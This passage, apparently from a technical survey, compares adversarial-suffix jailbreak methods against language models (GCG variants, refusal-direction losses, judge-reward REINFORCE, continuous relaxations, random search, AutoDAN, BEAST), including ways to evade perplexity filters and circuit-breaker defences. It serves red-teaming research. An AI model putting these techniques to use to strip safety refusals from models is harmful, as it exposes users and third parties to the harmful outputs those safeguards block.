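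$$\mathcal{L} = w_t \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} - w_a\, a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the average attention on the suffix tokens. With GCG's token search, this raised success rates by about 7 percentage points on Llama-2 models and 10 on Gemma models, much less than AdvPrefix gained on newer models.

Activation losses are computed from the model's internal activations instead of a target response. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), on which they build, reports that refusal in a range of open chat models depends on one direction in the space of these activations. To find such a direction $d$, researchers average a layer's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. Removing $d$ from the activations largely turns off refusals. An attacker who can only write text can't remove $d$, but can look for a suffix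 that keeps the activations from pointing along it.

Cakar and colleagues tested five losses of this kind. If $h_{\ell,p}(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $p$, the narrowest loss measures how far one activation points along the direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}}(x) = \left(\frac{h_{14,\text{last}}(x) \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}\right)^2.$$

Removing the direction had the most effect at layer 14 and the last position of the instruction. The broadest loss averages the same quantity over all layers and positions. The other three losses cover a single layer, cover a single position, or push the activation past zero.

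All five used GCG's search with standard settings and 200 steps, on Llama-2-7B-Chat. This holds the optimiser and the number of steps constant, though 200 steps is fewer than GCG's usual 500. The researchers tested one suffix per method on new requests, with these results:

| Method | No refusal phrase found | Harmful according to the HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 39% | 0% |
| GCG with target response | 76% | 0% |
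| Single activation | 84% | 4% |
| All layers and positions | 91% | 1% |
| Direction removed inside the model | 98% | 62% |

The phrase count suggests a clear gain, but it also marks 39% of requests as successes when there is no attack. The suffixes stopped the model from using refusal phrases but, according to the HarmBench judge, almost never made it produce a harmful answer. Cakar and colleagues infer from the phrase count that refusal is spread across the model, though they allow that the broad loss may just give the search a richer gradient. The judge's scores support neither explanation, since they are slightly higher for the single-activation loss.

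### Targets that are not text

Huang and colleagues use a scoring model $S$ to estimate the probability that a response is unsafe, and search for the input that maximises this score for the attacked model's reply. Their method, NTA, splits the problem in two because the reply consists of discrete tokens, so no gradient passes from the score back to the suffix.

It first treats the current reply as a table of raw token scores $z$ and adjusts these by gradient descent to reduce

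$$-\log S(z) + \lambda\big(1 - \cos(e(z_0), e(z))\big).$$

Here $z_0$ is the reply before adjustment and $e$ turns a reply into a vector that represents its meaning. The second term keeps the adjusted reply close to something the model might write. NTA then adjusts a continuous version of the suffix to reduce the mean squared error between the attacked model's scores and $z$, converts the suffix to tokens, and repeats.

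Huang and colleagues prove that solving the two parts also solves the original problem, but the proof assumes that prompts and replies are continuous. Tokens are discrete, so the proof doesn't cover converting a continuous solution into tokens, which is where many continuous relaxations fail.

On 100 requests to Llama-3, with 100 iterations each, NTA had a success rate of 97% and GCG 24%, according to the HarmBench judge. NTA took 4.8 hours and GCG 42.8. The comparison puts GCG at a disadvantage, because it normally runs for longer and reached 41% with its default settings. The two methods also differ in both optimiser and objective, so the comparison doesn't show how much the non-textual target contributes. With three general-purpose models as judges, NTA's success rate was between 56% and 82%, still above GCG's 27% to 44%.

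### Rewarding sampled responses

Geisler and colleagues also optimise a judge's score, but they keep the existing optimisers, which makes their evidence more informative. Let $R(y)$ be the judge's score for response $y$, between 0 and 1. The attacker wants to maximise the average score over the responses the model might give:

$$J(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, R(y).$$

If $R(y)$ is an accurate probability that $y$ is harmful, then $J(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ leads to a harmful response. The score depends on the response and the original request but not on the suffix, so only $p$ changes when the suffix does. Since $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$,

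$$\nabla J(x) = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla p(y \mid x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x).$$

The last expression is an average over the model's own responses. An attacker can estimate it by sampling $K$ responses, scoring them and weighting the gradient of each response's log-probability by that response's score. This is REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method from 1992. It doesn't require gradients to pass through the judge or the sampled tokens.

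With few samples the estimate is noisy, so the researchers subtract from each score the average score of the other samples:

$$\nabla J(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(R(y_k) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} R(y_j)\Big)\nabla \log p(y_k \mid x).$$

For example, suppose the attacker wants a weather report in the style of a pirate, and four sampled replies score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their weights are 0.8, −0.27, −0.27 and −0.27, so the search makes the first reply more likely and the other three less likely. The token-forcing loss is the special case with one fixed reply and a score of 1.

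Early in an attack, almost every sample is a refusal with a score near zero, so the estimate contains little information. Geisler and colleagues therefore use up to four responses, only one of them sampled at random: the usual target opening with a continuation, the random sample, the greedy response, and the most likely harmful response found so far. This biases the estimate but helps guide the search. With GCG on Llama 3, adding the stored harmful response raised the success rate to 56%, and also adding the greedy response raised it to 73%.

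They tested the objective on 200 HarmBench requests, using GCG and projected gradient descent (PGD) on a continuous relaxation of the prompt. They left each attack's other settings unchanged.

| Model | GCG, fixed target | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, fixed target | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
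| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

For GCG, the judge that supplied the rewards also scored the results, so some of the gain may come from exploiting its errors. For PGD, the search and the evaluation used different judges. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the attack success rate for 128-token responses was 96% under the search judge and 70% under the evaluation judge. The search had partly overfitted to its own judge, but success rates for full-length responses still improved on every model under the evaluation judge.

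For the same number of steps, REINFORCE took much more computing time. A REINFORCE step took on average 9.4 times as long as an ordinary step with GCG and 33.3 times as long with PGD. On Llama 3, an ordinary GCG step took 1.3 seconds and a REINFORCE step between 2.6 and 13.2 seconds. In the slowest case, generating the responses took 3.4 seconds and judging them took 0.6. Most of the rest was spent computing the probability of these longer responses for all 512 candidate suffixes. To allow for the extra time, the researchers gave ordinary GCG 5,000 steps on 50 requests to two of the models. On Llama 3, REINFORCE still did better for most running times.

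The improvement comes largely from using the REINFORCE objective to select the best candidate in each batch. With this selection, GCG did well using its usual gradient, and even random token swaps beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin.

AdvPrefix takes less computation than REINFORCE and comes close to it on Llama 3, where GCG with AdvPrefix reached a 70% success rate. Choosing the openings took about five minutes per request on two processors, whereas 500 REINFORCE steps would take between 22 and 110 minutes on one. Combining the two methods reached 81%. The differences were larger on a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that changes how the model processes harmful requests internally. GCG reached 2% on that version with the usual target, 14% with AdvPrefix, 23% with REINFORCE and 48% with both. The paper's headline figure of 50% covers only requests on which an attack had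 already succeeded against the undefended model.

### Fluency and perplexity filters

None of these objectives requires the suffix to be readable, and GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish. A defender can exploit this by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising. For a text of $m$ tokens it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\Big).$$

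A perplexity filter rejects inputs above some threshold. Attackers can respond by adding a fluency term to the loss, so that the search also prefers suffixes a language model finds likely. COLD-Attack, which Guo, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2024, minimises a weighted sum of such terms:

$$E(s) = \lambda_1 E_{\text{target}}(s) + \lambda_2 E_{\text{fluency}}(s) + \dots$$

It represents the suffix $s$ as continuous token scores and repeatedly moves them down the gradient of $E$ while adding random noise, a procedure called Langevin dynamics. It then turns the scores into text.

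In Huang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3, a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 24% to 5%, but COLD-Attack stayed at 42% and NTA at 97%. Neither of NTA's losses includes a term for readability, so something else must explain why the filter didn't lower its success rate.

Requiring fluent text shrinks the search space. If about 50 tokens read naturally at each position, the number of possible 20-token suffixes falls from $10^{90}$ to about $10^{34}$, and the suffixes with the lowest target loss may not be among them. A larger $\lambda_2$ makes the text more natural but limits how much it can influence the model.

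COLD-Attack scores higher than GCG, but it uses a different optimiser, so the comparison doesn't show that prompts can be made fluent without lowering the success rate. *AdvPrefix* offers a somewhat closer comparison, since Zhu and colleagues gave the same kind of chosen opening to GCG and to AutoDAN, an earlier attack that uses a language model to guide its choice of tokens. AutoDAN's prompts were 200 tokens long and GCG's were 40. Their success rates were within two percentage points on Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, but AutoDAN reached only 40% on Llama-2 and 36% on Gemma-2, compared with 73% and 51% for GCG.

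## Making the token search faster and more reliable

In each iteration, GCG uses a gradient to shortlist token swaps, computes the exact loss for a batch of them and makes the swap with the lowest loss. Later methods change one of these steps, divide the compute differently, or replace single swaps with a search over mixtures of tokens. Most papers report clear gains over GCG, but they use different models, judges and amounts of compute. When *Claudini* tested 33 methods under the same conditions, many of the gains shrank or disappeared.

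### Improving the shortlist

GCG computes a new gradient in every iteration and discards the previous one. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, keep a running average instead. If $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$, their method, MAC, ranks tokens by

$$m_t = \mu\, m_{t-1} + (1-\mu)\, g_t,$$

where $\mu$ sets how much of the past to keep. With $\mu = 0$, the formula gives the current gradient, as in GCG. Averaging tends to cancel noise that changes from step to step, so a token that looks good repeatedly keeps a high rank. Neural networks are commonly trained with the same technique, called momentum.

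Momentum made little difference when each suffix served a single request. After 20 steps on Vicuna, GCG succeeded on 75.0% of requests without momentum, 76.6% with the best of four momentum settings, and 72.4% with the highest setting. When one suffix had to work for many requests, the average success rate was 38.1% without momentum and 48.6% with it. But results varied widely across the five runs, and the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. The judge also checked only for refusal phrases.

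The baseline in the second comparison may be weaker than the original GCG. Zou and colleagues added up the gradients of all the active requests at each step, whereas Zhang and Wei's algorithm takes the requests one at a time. Momentum may therefore partly restore the averaging across requests that was already in the original method.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, change how the gradient is computed. A language model passes each token's vector through a stack of blocks, and each block adds a correction to it:

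$$z_{m+1} = z_m + R_m(z_m).$$

A gradient flowing back through a block therefore has two parts. One goes through the skip connection, which carries $z_m$ forward unchanged, and the other goes through the module $R_m$. Li and colleagues multiply the second part by 0.5 and call the method LSGM. This doesn't change the forward pass, so the losses used to choose a token swap are still exact.

They took the idea from transfer attacks on image classifiers, where an attacker has to use one model's gradient to attack another. They argue that GCG has a similar problem because its gradient is also an imperfect guide to the real loss.

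On 100 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, LSGM raised the share of suffixes that produced the exact target opening from 54% to 72%. The success rate measured by the HarmBench judge rose from 38% to 62%. Weakening the skip connection's gradient instead cut both rates to zero.

Li and colleagues also looked for the reason and found that, in most blocks, the gradients through the skip connection and the module pointed in partly opposite directions, so each weakened the other. They then changed one token and inserted the resulting values into one branch at a time. Changes in the skip connection affected the loss much more than changes in the module, which supports giving the skip connection more weight. A second technique, LILA, guides the search using the change in the model's internal activations during a preliminary attack. Combining the two techniques raised the exact-match rate to 87%.

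TAO-Attack changes how the search ranks tokens, to stop distant tokens in a poor direction from coming first. Let $d_v$ be the difference between token $v$'s embedding and the current one, and $g$ the gradient at the current embedding. *TAO-Attack* first keeps the $k$ tokens with the highest cosine similarity to the downhill direction,

$$C_v = \frac{-g \cdot d_v}{\lVert g \rVert\, \lVert d_v \rVert},$$

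and then samples from these with probabilities proportional to $\exp(-g \cdot d_v / \tau)$. This favours larger estimated improvements, while GCG gives every shortlisted token the same chance.

For example, suppose embeddings have two dimensions and the loss falls at a rate of 1 along the first. Token A lies 3 units away in that direction and 4 units sideways, while token B lies 2 units away and only 0.2 sideways. GCG ranks A higher because the gradient predicts a fall of 3 for A and 2 for B. TAO-Attack ranks A lower because its cosine similarity is only 0.6, compared with 0.995 for B. Most of the move to A is sideways, and the loss may rise further out in that direction even though its slope is zero at the starting point.

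TAO-Attack had a success rate of 100% on Llama-2 in its own tests, compared with 54% for GCG, but part of that gain may come from its new loss function.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* uses a linear map to predict the gradient from the model's internal activations, which removes the backward pass. Building the shortlist then takes less compute, but the shortlist itself doesn't improve. At GCG's usual batch size this can save very little, since the gradients account for less than 1% of a run's compute. It could help more in a search that tests only a few candidates per step.

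### Cheaper tests and larger updates

*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) gives the cost of ordinary GCG as 9.2 seconds per iteration, or 1.3 hours per prompt. Probe sampling reduces this by using a smaller draft model to screen the candidates in three steps:

1. The draft model computes the loss of every candidate, while the attacked model computes the loss of a small sample, the probe set.
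2. The algorithm compares how the two models rank the probe set. The better they agree, the fewer candidates it keeps.
3. The attacked model computes exact losses for the candidates that the draft model ranked highest, and the search chooses among these.

Suppose the attacked model has 7 billion parameters, the draft model has 0.5 billion, and the batch contains 512 candidates. Screening the whole batch with the draft model takes about as much compute as 37 evaluations on the attacked model. Evaluating a probe set of 32 and 64 surviving candidates on the attacked model brings the total to the equivalent of about 133 evaluations, instead of 512. If the models disagree, more candidates survive and much of this reduction in compute is lost.

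In TAO-Attack's comparison on Llama-2, probe sampling succeeded on 56% of requests and GCG on 54%. Probe sampling is meant to save time, so a similar success rate is a good result.

Making several swaps per step can also speed up the search. Jia and colleagues combine some of the best single-token swaps into one update. In the earlier "tea" example, the search needed two iterations to replace "the the" with "cup leaf". A combined update could make both swaps at once and lower the loss from 1.5 to 0.4, because the two positions contribute separately to the loss. In a real model, two swaps that each lower the loss may raise it when combined, so the search has to test the combination.

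*TAO-Attack* and several other papers call Jia and colleagues' method I-GCG. *Claudini* calls it MC-GCG and uses "I-GCG" for Li and colleagues' method, so the "I-GCG" results in *Claudini* and *TAO-Attack* are for different attacks.

Results for Jia and colleagues' method also vary widely. In *TAO-Attack*, the method succeeded on 100% of requests to Llama-2, against 54% for GCG. In a harder 2026 test on the same model, which optimised one suffix on 20 requests and tried it on 200, the method reached 29.8% and GCG 43.7%. The method also uses new target responses and easier starting points, so neither comparison isolates the effect of changing several tokens at once.

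### Dividing the budget

A standard GCG run uses its whole budget to improve one suffix. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is wasteful because the suffix with the lowest loss early on may not lead to the best final result. Its method, BOSS, starts with ten runs of 30 steps each, then selects four of the resulting suffixes and improves each for another 50 steps. The total is 500 steps, the same as one standard run.

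BOSS also changes how the search chooses among finished suffixes. GCG's average loss can hide a complete failure on one request. For example, a suffix with losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.0 on four requests has an average of 0.9. A suffix with a loss of 1.0 on every request has a slightly higher average but no such failure. BOSS therefore combines the average loss over all requests with the average over the hardest ones. Before applying this score, it favours suffixes that bring nearly as many requests below a loss threshold as the best suffix does.

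BOSS raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2 from 43.7% to 78.7%, averaged over three random seeds. When the researchers used the new criteria only to choose which suffixes to continue, and chose the final suffix by average loss, the rate was 55.0%, so much of the gain came from choosing a better final suffix. This fits the earlier finding that the suffix with the lowest loss is often not the most successful.

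*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DJA, an attack that adjusts its search effort and suffix length to each request. DJA works in rounds of ten iterations. In each round it samples replies from the attacked model and uses the most promising one as the next target response, sampling more if none is good enough. If the search stalls, DJA changes the number of iterations and the learning rate, then lengthens the suffix if that fails. On easy requests, it can finish early with a short suffix.

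Xiu and colleagues report that DJA had a 100% success rate on 40 models, with an average of 13.7 rounds and 7.3 suffix tokens. On four of these models, the best earlier attacks averaged 53.2%. But the same scorer chose DJA's targets during the search and rated the final answers, so DJA could exploit the scorer's errors in a way that most of the other attacks could not. DJA also changed the objective, so the result doesn't show how much the flexible budget contributed.

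ACG, from the company Haize Labs, changes the search settings on a schedule during the run. The company claimed a 38-fold speed-up in the title of its 2024 announcement. But in *Claudini*'s test, ACG had an average loss of 6.43, well above GCG's 4.43. That test limited the number of arithmetic operations rather than the running time, so faster code or better use of hardware could not improve a method's result.

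### Searching over mixtures of tokens

Continuous relaxations postpone choosing individual tokens. They give each suffix position a set of non-negative weights, one for every token in the vocabulary, that add up to one. At each position, the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. Because the weights vary continuously, ordinary gradient descent can adjust every position at once.

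But the attack eventually has to round each mixture to one token, usually the one with the largest weight, and this can undo much of the progress.

In the "tea" example, suppose "cup" is missing from the vocabulary and the second token is "leaf". The best value for the first position is still 1, which gradient descent can reach by mixing two-thirds "the", with an embedding of 0, and one-third "kettle", with an embedding of 3. The loss is then 0.4 and "tea" has a probability of 67%. No available token has an embedding of 1, so the mixture has to be rounded. Rounding it to "the" raises the loss to 0.9 and cuts the probability to 41%.

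The main methods deal with this problem in different ways:

- **GBDA** (2021) learns a probability for each token at every position, using a smooth approximation of random sampling. Its designers built it to attack text classifiers.
- **PEZ** (2023) rounds at every step. It calculates the gradient at the rounded tokens but applies the update to a continuous vector that it keeps in the background.
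- **PGD** (2024) takes a gradient step, moves the weights back to the nearest valid mixture and limits how widely they can spread across tokens.
- **ADC** (2024) starts with unrestricted mixtures and gradually reduces the number of tokens in each one.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, developed ADC after finding that direct rounding made the loss rise sharply. ADC sets the number of tokens allowed at each position according to how well the attack is doing:

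$$S = e^{w},$$

where $w$ is the number of target tokens that the model currently predicts wrongly. With 15 wrong tokens, $S$ is over three million, far more than the vocabulary, so there is no restriction. With five wrong tokens it is 148, with two it is about 7, and with none it is 1, which leaves a single token at each position.

An ADC run has the following steps:

1. It creates 16 random starting suffixes, each made of mixtures over the whole vocabulary, and optimises them separately.
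2. It runs the model forward and backward to get the loss and its gradient with respect to every weight.
3. It updates the weights with a large learning rate and strong momentum, ignoring for the moment the rule that they must form a valid mixture.
4. It keeps the $S$ largest weights at each position, sets the others to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one.
5. It rounds a copy to real tokens and tests whether that suffix works. If not, the search continues from the unrounded mixtures, for up to 5,000 steps.

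$S$ is rarely a whole number. When one target token is wrong, it is about 2.72, so in a 20-token suffix ADC allows three tokens at 14 randomly chosen positions and two at the other six. This makes the change from mixtures to single tokens more gradual.

ADC, the method of Hu and colleagues, sets token weights to zero directly instead of using the usual softmax formula to keep them valid. Under softmax, a weight near zero also has a gradient near zero, so a token the search has discarded can hardly return. Setting the weight to zero directly leaves its gradient intact.

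The changing limit and the momentum both raise the success rate. On Llama-2, the full method succeeded on 96.2% of requests. With the limit fixed at one, two or three tokens per position, it succeeded on 29.0%, 62.3% and 0% respectively. Without momentum, it succeeded on only 4.0%, a far larger effect than momentum had on GCG in Zhang and Wei's tests.

GCG succeeded on 53.8% of the same requests and took 20.6 minutes on average, compared with 11.1 for ADC. But ADC got Llama-2 to reproduce only 32.6% of target strings exactly, compared with 41.3% for GCG. Hu and colleagues found that ADC slows down once the loss is low, because its learning rate stays large. They therefore built a hybrid, ADC+, which runs ADC from eight starting points and, if that fails, passes the best suffix to GCG for 100 steps. With ADC+, Llama-2 reproduced 75.4% of the strings. Mixtures of tokens seem to help the search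 find a promising region, and exact token swaps can then complete the search.

Whether ADC uses less compute than GCG depends on how one counts a backward pass. Hu and colleagues count it as one forward pass, because the attack only needs gradients for the input. By that measure, ADC's maximum compute is 93% of GCG's. *Claudini* counts a backward pass as two forward passes, which would put ADC's compute about a quarter above GCG's. With a fixed amount of compute, the second count leaves fewer steps for methods that rely heavily on gradients.

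### Testing the methods under the same conditions

The table extends the earlier comparison from *Claudini*, in which each method had $10^{17}$ operations to force random target tokens. It shows average losses (lower is better) over five models, for targets that the researchers had not used for tuning.

| Method | Main change | Default settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 4.43 | 3.26 |
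| LSGM | Weaker gradients from modules | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| "I-GCG" (Li and colleagues) | Refined gradients | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| TAO-Attack | Direction before distance | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| MAC | Momentum | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| MC-GCG | Several swaps per step | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| Probe sampling | Small model screens candidates | 4.10 | Not tuned |
| PGD | Mixtures of tokens | 4.44 | Not reported |
| ADC | Mixtures with a shrinking limit | 4.47 | 6.03 |
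| ACG | Scheduled settings | 6.43 | Not reported |
| GBDA | Learned token probabilities | 11.01 | Not reported |
| PEZ | Rounding at every step | 11.21 | Not reported |

These losses appear to be averages per target token. A model that gave all 32,000 tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.4 per token, close to the results of the weakest methods. A loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1% for each target token, and 3.23 to about 4%. The best published methods made progress but were still, on average, far from making the models output the whole target.

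With default settings, most later methods did no better than GCG. Only seven of the 27 entries for methods published after it had a lower average loss, and some of the 27 are variants of the same attack. PGD and ADC had almost the same average loss as GCG, but ADC's loss varied widely between models. It was 0.27 on Gemma-2-2B, by far the lowest of any published method, but higher than GCG's on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B.

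The researchers then tuned 25 of the methods with Optuna, a program that searches automatically for better settings, using 100 trials per method on Qwen-2.5-7B. Tuning made GCG almost as good as its best untuned successor. GCG improved on all five models, although Optuna had tuned it on only one. On Llama-2-7B, where many attack papers report their gains, tuned GCG had the lowest average loss of any method in the study, at 3.05.

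A new attack can therefore look better than GCG even if its central idea contributes nothing, because its designers tuned its settings and left GCG's unchanged. *Claudini* recommends comparing new attacks with tuned baselines, or giving both the same tuning.

But tuning only GCG would be just as unfair to its successors. When GCG and its successors were all tuned, MAC kept most of its advantage, with a loss 0.52 below GCG's, compared with 0.58 before tuning. LSGM's advantage shrank from 1.20 to 0.29 and MC-GCG's from 0.55 to 0.06. TAO-Attack's loss went from 1.17 below GCG's to 0.20 above it. Better gradients and momentum therefore seem to help beyond what tuning can achieve, but the evidence for the other changes is weaker.

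The smaller differences don't support a firm ranking, because results varied a lot between targets. Tuning on one model can also worsen results on another. It lowered ADC's loss on Qwen from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on Llama-2 from 6.63 to 10.89. Even on Qwen, the best tuned version of Li and colleagues' method reached a loss of 1.41 on the targets used for tuning but only 2.24 on new ones, because some of the settings had been fitted to the tuning targets.

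*Claudini*'s test also leaves out much of what makes some attacks effective. To compare the searches alone, the researchers removed refusal penalties, judge-based rewards, extra weight on the first token and terms for readable text. They tested TAO-Attack with only its new ranking, without its two-stage loss. They rewarded the REINFORCE version of GCG for matching target tokens instead of using a judge's score, and it finished near the bottom with an average loss of about 16. That result is a poor guide to its value as a jailbreak, since it had outperformed ordinary GCG on every model in Geisler and colleagues' jailbreak experiments.

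The test also used a separate suffix for each target, so it can't confirm or refute the gains that MAC and BOSS reported for suffixes meant to work on many requests. A search for those suffixes has to balance different requests as well as lower the loss.

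## Searching without gradients

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, so an attacker with grey-box access can test random swaps instead. In the earlier "tea" example, three of the eight possible single-token swaps from "the the" lower the loss. A real 20-token suffix has 640,000 possible swaps, and the share that lowers the loss is probably much smaller, so a random search wastes more of its tests.

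An attacker with black-box access can have another language model revise the prompt after each failure, as the next section describes. A simpler option is to send random variations of the request until one works.

The experiments below used models from 2023 and 2024, so their success rates are historical. They are still useful for comparing the methods.

### Random search on the first token

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) combined random search with a hand-written prompt. The prompt wraps the request in rules about how to answer and ends with a 25-token suffix. At each step, the algorithm changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position in the suffix. It keeps the change if the model becomes more likely to begin its reply with a chosen word, usually "Sure".

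The attack can work through a commercial API because it targets a single token. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position of the reply. With these, an attacker can track the probability that the reply starts with "Sure", but not the probability of a whole sentence that the model never starts to write.

The search stops when it succeeds or after 10,000 steps, and it can be restarted up to ten times. Each step takes one query, so a full run without restarts takes 10,000 queries, compared with 256,000 evaluations for a standard GCG run. Starting from a suffix that had worked on an easier request, which the researchers call self-transfer, shortened the search to fewer than 200 steps for most requests.

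The researchers tested 50 harmful requests and counted a success only if GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the reply 10 out of 10. Their results partly separate the contribution of the prompt from that of the search:

| Model | Prompt alone | With random search | With random search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
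| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | Not needed | Not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | Not reported | 96% |
| GPT-4o, custom prompt | 72% | Not reported | 100% |

On the Llama models, the prompt never worked without random search, while on GPT-3.5 Turbo it worked just as well alone. The standard prompt never worked on GPT-4o, and adding random search hardly helped. The researchers had to write a new prompt, which reached a 72% success rate without any search.

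The effect of the starting prompt is even clearer on R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. The standard prompt succeeded on 8% of requests, and adding random search and self-transfer raised this only to 12%. A different prompt, which included an example of the desired behaviour, reached 90% alone and 100% with random search.

Every run started from a hand-written prompt, so these results don't show how well random search works from a plain request. For GPT-4o, the researchers had already done some of the searching themselves when they refined the prompt by hand while watching its effect on the log-probabilities for one request.

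### Random search from a plain request

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) introduces RAILS, a method that drops the hand-written prompt. It starts from the request and a suffix of random tokens. In each iteration, it makes 1,024 variants by swapping tokens at random, computes their losses and continues from the best one. This is close to GCG with random proposals. A run of 400 to 600 iterations takes about 410,000 to 614,000 evaluations.

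RAILS adds a stricter loss to the usual one. Let $y_k$ be the $k$-th target token and $\hat{y}_i$ the token that the model would write at position $i$ under greedy decoding. The loss at position $k$ is

$$\ell_k = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if } \hat{y}_i \neq y_i \text{ for some } i < k, \\ -\log p(y_k \mid x, y_{1:k-1}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This loss addresses the token shift that Zhou and colleagues described. With a ten-token target, a wrong first token adds a penalty of 100 at each of the other nine positions. The search therefore has to correct the first token before it can gain anything from the later ones. RAILS weights this loss at 0.9 and the ordinary token-forcing loss at 0.1.

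RAILS also stores every suffix it tests. When the search ends, it selects 100 of them, the 50 with the lowest losses and 50 that were the best in randomly chosen iterations. The attacked model generates a full response to the prompt with each suffix, a judge identifies which suffixes succeeded, and up to 20 of those go on to the final test.

RAILS succeeded on 90% of requests to Llama-2 and 93% to Llama-3, compared with 44% and 9% for GCG. The RAILS rates are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests a test set of only 41 requests.

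A second experiment explains most of the difference. Nurlanov and colleagues gave both methods 250,000 evaluations, a 20-token suffix and one final prompt on Llama-2. Without the stricter loss and the stored suffixes, RAILS reached 42% (±4 points) and GCG 45% (±5 points), so at this budget random proposals were about as good as those from the gradient. The full method reached 80%, and still reached 77% without the stricter loss, so nearly all of the gain came from choosing among stored suffixes.

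GCG didn't have this selection step, but could use it just as easily. BOSS, a method by Xiao and colleagues, had already improved GCG considerably by changing how the final suffix is chosen. The main comparison between RAILS and GCG therefore mostly measures the value of trying 100 candidates before the final test.

### Searching for readable prompts

Random token swaps usually produce gibberish. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead evolves whole prompts made of ordinary sentences. It starts from a hand-written DAN-type jailbreak, which a language model rewords to create a varied population of prompts. (The AutoDAN compared with AdvPrefix earlier is a different attack, which chooses individual tokens.)

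The algorithm scores each prompt by its fitness, the log-probability of the target response. It copies the fittest prompts unchanged into the next generation. To produce the rest, it picks parent prompts with probabilities proportional to $e^{S}$, where $S$ is the fitness, so a prompt with a fitness of −1 is 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one with a fitness of −2. It then swaps sentences between parents and uses a language model to reword some of the resulting prompts.

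A harmless version of this search might look for a prompt that makes a model begin with "Ahoy, captain". If one prompt sets the scene on a ship and another ends with a clear instruction about tone, a child prompt can inherit both. AutoDAN also searches at the level of words. It scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, then replaces words with higher-scoring near-synonyms. If prompts with "sailor" do better than prompts with "seaman", "sailor" becomes more common in the population.

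AutoDAN's search ends when the reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals, or when the iterations run out. On Llama-2, it took an average of 715 seconds per request on one processor and succeeded on 61% of requests, compared with 922 seconds and 45% for GCG. These success rates come from checking replies for refusal phrases, but the gap was similar when a language model judged the replies, at 66% to 43%. A perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate on Llama-2 to zero and left AutoDAN's unchanged.

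Liu and colleagues also measured how much each part of the method contributes. The original DAN prompt succeeded on only 2% of requests to Llama-2. A basic genetic search that started from a simpler instruction of similar length reached 27%, and starting from DAN instead raised this to 42%. Adding rewording by a language model raised it to 56%, and adding the word-level search raised it to 61%. As in Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiments, a prompt that hardly worked alone was a useful starting point.

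These results depend heavily on the test setup. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-2 without a system prompt, and report that the genetic search does poorly when the model has a robust system prompt. Nurlanov and colleagues, using figures from earlier work, report that AutoDAN succeeded on only 2% of requests to Llama-2.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEAST, which builds a suffix from left to right by beam search. It keeps $k$ unfinished suffixes at a time. For each one, it samples $k$ next tokens from the attacked model's predictions, which keeps the text fairly readable. It then scores all $k^2$ extended suffixes by how likely they make the target response and keeps the best $k$.

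The search stops at 40 tokens and returns the best suffix it found at any length. With $k = 15$, it scores 225 candidates for every token after the first, or 8,775 in total. This took 2.65 minutes on one processor and succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna-7B. With $k = 3$, the search took ten seconds and succeeded on 66%.

On Llama-2-7B, BEAST reached a success rate of only 9% in one minute and 12% in two. One likely reason is that it considers only tokens to which the model assigns high probability and never changes a token after choosing it. GCG and RAILS can later replace any token in the suffix.

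Even the Vicuna result depends on how one measures success. Sadasivan and colleagues sampled five replies and recorded a success if any contained no refusal phrase. Human raters agreed with this measure on Vicuna, judging 96% of 50 attacks successful. But in the comparison Nurlanov and colleagues reproduce, BEAST succeeded on only 12% of requests to Vicuna. Differences in the requests, the settings and the judge may explain part of that gap.

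### Repeated sampling

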